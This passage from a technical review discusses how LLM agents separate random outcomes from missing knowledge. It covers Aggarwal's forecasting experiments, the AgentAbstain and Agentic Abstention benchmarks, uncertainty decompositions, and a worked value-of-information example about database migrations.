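In a separate experiment with 24 cases, Aggarwal tested whether the panel had to be true. The models committed 24.5% of the time when they saw a few real figures, 37.6% when they saw a full real panel, and 36.8% when they saw a panel on which every figure was false because it came from another date.

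These averages combine models that behaved very differently. Four models never committed, although one of them mostly gave answers that Aggarwal's software couldn't read. Three others committed at least 88% of the time whatever they saw. Most of the effect came from three Claude models, which together committed 1.4% of the time when shown a few figures and 40.3% when shown either the real or the invented panel.

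The models could not have detected that the numbers were false, so treating both panels alike was reasonable. If they made a mistake, it was treating any panel of this type as a reason to forecast a price's direction.

Whether the models made a mistake depends on what counts as commitment. By this measure, a model that answered "50%" had committed, even though a well-informed forecaster should give that answer for a coin toss. With the full panel, the models' probabilities were on average only 7.7 points from 50%, compared with 4.7 points without any data. If only answers at least 15 points from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full panel drops from 54.0% to 7.5%. The panel mostly led models to give a cautious forecast instead of declining to give one.

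An agent facing a random outcome has reason to stop checking, but not always to decline. In Case A, an agent that would lose 20 points from a failure should forecast a 20% chance of failure and run the script, even though nothing it could look up would predict the timeout. By Aggarwal's measure, a similar forecast about a share price would count as an error.

The forecasts were still worse than always forecasting 50%, with an average squared error of 0.281 instead of 0.250. Slight overconfidence explains only a small part of this gap, since a forecast 7.7 points away from 50% adds only $0.077^2 \approx 0.006$ to the expected error when the outcome is truly unpredictable. The rest arose because the forecasts tended to be in the wrong direction. If the outcomes were unpredictable, that can only have been bad luck. The models agreed with one another 90% of the time, mostly because they followed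 recent price trends, so they would have been wrong together in a period when trends reversed.

Aggarwal then told the models to classify each question as knowable or not before choosing what to do. With the full panel, they called the question irreducible 90% of the time. Across the full-panel and no-data questions, they committed after calling a question irreducible only 4 times out of 910 (0.4%). The instruction reduced commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%.

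The models can therefore identify this kind of uncertainty when told to look for it, but often don't otherwise. But the 0.4% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The option to decline described the outcome as one that no tool or analysis could reliably resolve, so once a model had classified a question as irreducible, any other choice would have contradicted that classification.

Aggarwal also cites Sun and colleagues (2026), who used a model's internal activations to predict whether it needed a tool. Their predictions scored 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, and were substantially better than the model's own written reasoning. This too suggests that agents have information about what they need to check but don't always use it.

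Useless checks are more direct evidence that a model fails to recognise randomness. Aggarwal gave the 12 models further questions about cryptocurrency prices, sports results and the weather. With the most detailed data, they chose to search the web in about 15% of their decisions. Four models never searched, while Grok 4.20 searched 36% of the time. When the data shown could answer a question, the same models never declined to answer and were almost always right, so they had no trouble reading the data.

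Some searches may have been justified. News of an injury could improve a forecast about a match, and the weather panel included a rain forecast that had some value even ten days ahead. The price questions are the cleanest test, because Aggarwal checked that prices were about equally likely to rise or fall.

Training can teach a model to decline such questions. Aggarwal trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, and the model then never committed to an answer on the original 40 cases. But under a prompt that left no room for reasoning, the trained models often searched the web for an answer that didn't exist yet. One model trained on a slightly smaller set of cases gave a probability for all 48 of the unpredictable cryptocurrency and weather questions.

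### Benchmarks for abstaining

Aggarwal describes two other benchmarks from 2026 that test whether agents abstain while working in software environments. *Agentic Abstention*, by Luo, Wen and Wang, studies when an agent should stop instead of continuing to act. *AgentAbstain*, by Liu and colleagues, contains 263 paired tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should act in one version of each task and abstain in the other, so it can't do well by always acting or always abstaining.

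The best of 17 models had a paired accuracy of 59.5% on *AgentAbstain*. Liu and colleagues found that a model's ability to abstain was largely independent of its ability to solve tasks. Aggarwal found something similar on the questions about prices, sports and weather. With the most detailed data, Claude Haiku 4.5 never committed, while the larger Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 committed 71% and 86% of the time.

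Testing only whether an agent abstains can't show whether it distinguishes ignorance from randomness. If a failed migration loses 60 points, an agent that abstains in both Case A and Case B avoids the dangerous action both times, even though it should have read the setting in Case B. To detect this mistake, a benchmark would need some tasks with a useful check and others with only useless checks.

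### Matching each source to a response

Some researchers want agents to identify where their uncertainty comes from in more detail than two labels allow. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, separate uncertainty about what the agent will do from uncertainty about what it will observe in return. They write the total uncertainty $U$ of a task with $T$ steps as

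$$U = U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big[\, U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i) \,\big] .$$

Here $A_i$ is the agent's action, $O_i$ is the user's reply or the tool's result, and $E_i$ is the state of the environment, including the database. PROUR's scores concern the term for $A_i$, whereas the term for $O_i$ concerns what the action will do.

In principle, this formula distinguishes the two migration cases. The state $E_i$ includes settings that the agent hasn't read, and in Case B the setting determines the result. The 0.722 bits therefore belong to the starting-state term in Case B and to the observation term in Case A. But an agent that can't see the whole state can't tell from its 20% forecast which term the bits belong to.

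Oh and colleagues show that the observation term is difficult to estimate even roughly. In a later version of τ-bench, a language model plays the user. They had the agent's own model assign probabilities to the user's messages, and these differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages. They suggest using a separate language model as an approximate world model. They also point out that high uncertainty about an action may mean either that the agent doesn't know what to do or that several actions would work equally well. PROUR's average entropy doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

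*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* keeps the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and adds three more sources of uncertainty, each with suitable responses. The table applies the paper's scheme to the migration.

| Source | Migration example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | "The customer database" could mean either of two databases | Ask the user |
| Epistemic | The model has never learned what a setting does | Look it up or hand over the decision |
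| Tools and environment | The agent hasn't read the setting, or the network is unreliable | Verify, repeat the query or consult another source |
| Earlier steps | The script uses a table name that the agent misread | Replan, undo or step in early |
| Other agents | Several agents with the same blind spot approve a faulty script | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views |

This is more practical than a single score because asking a user and looking up documentation are different actions. But Case A and Case B both belong in the row for tools and environment, even though they need different responses. Checking the setting solves the problem in Case B but doesn't help in Case A, where repeating the run helps only if a failed run does little damage.

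A list of sources can therefore suggest where an agent might look, but the agent still has to estimate the value of information to decide whether looking is worthwhile.

### Does the split do better than a single score?

None of these agent experiments isolates the benefit of separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Li and colleagues compared PROUR with a prompted choice and with versions that could only ask or only check, but not with a threshold on total entropy. Matsnev changed both the instructions and the number of scores. Kumar and colleagues compared agents with and without beliefs, and Aggarwal tested an instruction to classify questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that input clarification ensembling beat total entropy at detecting ambiguous questions, but that test didn't involve an agent deciding what to do.

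A fair test would include situations that have the same total uncertainty but where checking helps in only some of them. For example, suppose half of an agent's migrations are like Case A and half are like Case B, a failure loses 20 points, and reading the setting deducts $c$ points. An agent that sees only the total uncertainty has to treat every migration alike. It averages $6 - c$ points per migration if it always reads the setting and 4 points if it never does. An agent that can tell the cases apart reads the setting only in Case B and averages $6 - c/2$.

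The split helps most when $c$ is 2, where it raises the average from 4 points to 5. If reading the setting takes off no points, the agent can always read it, and if reading it takes off 4 points or more, the agent gains nothing by doing so even in Case B. A benchmark can therefore show the benefit only if checks take off enough points that the agent shouldn't make all of them, but few enough that some are worthwhile. The success rates for PROUR don't subtract anything for checks, so they could miss much of the benefit of knowing which checks to skip.
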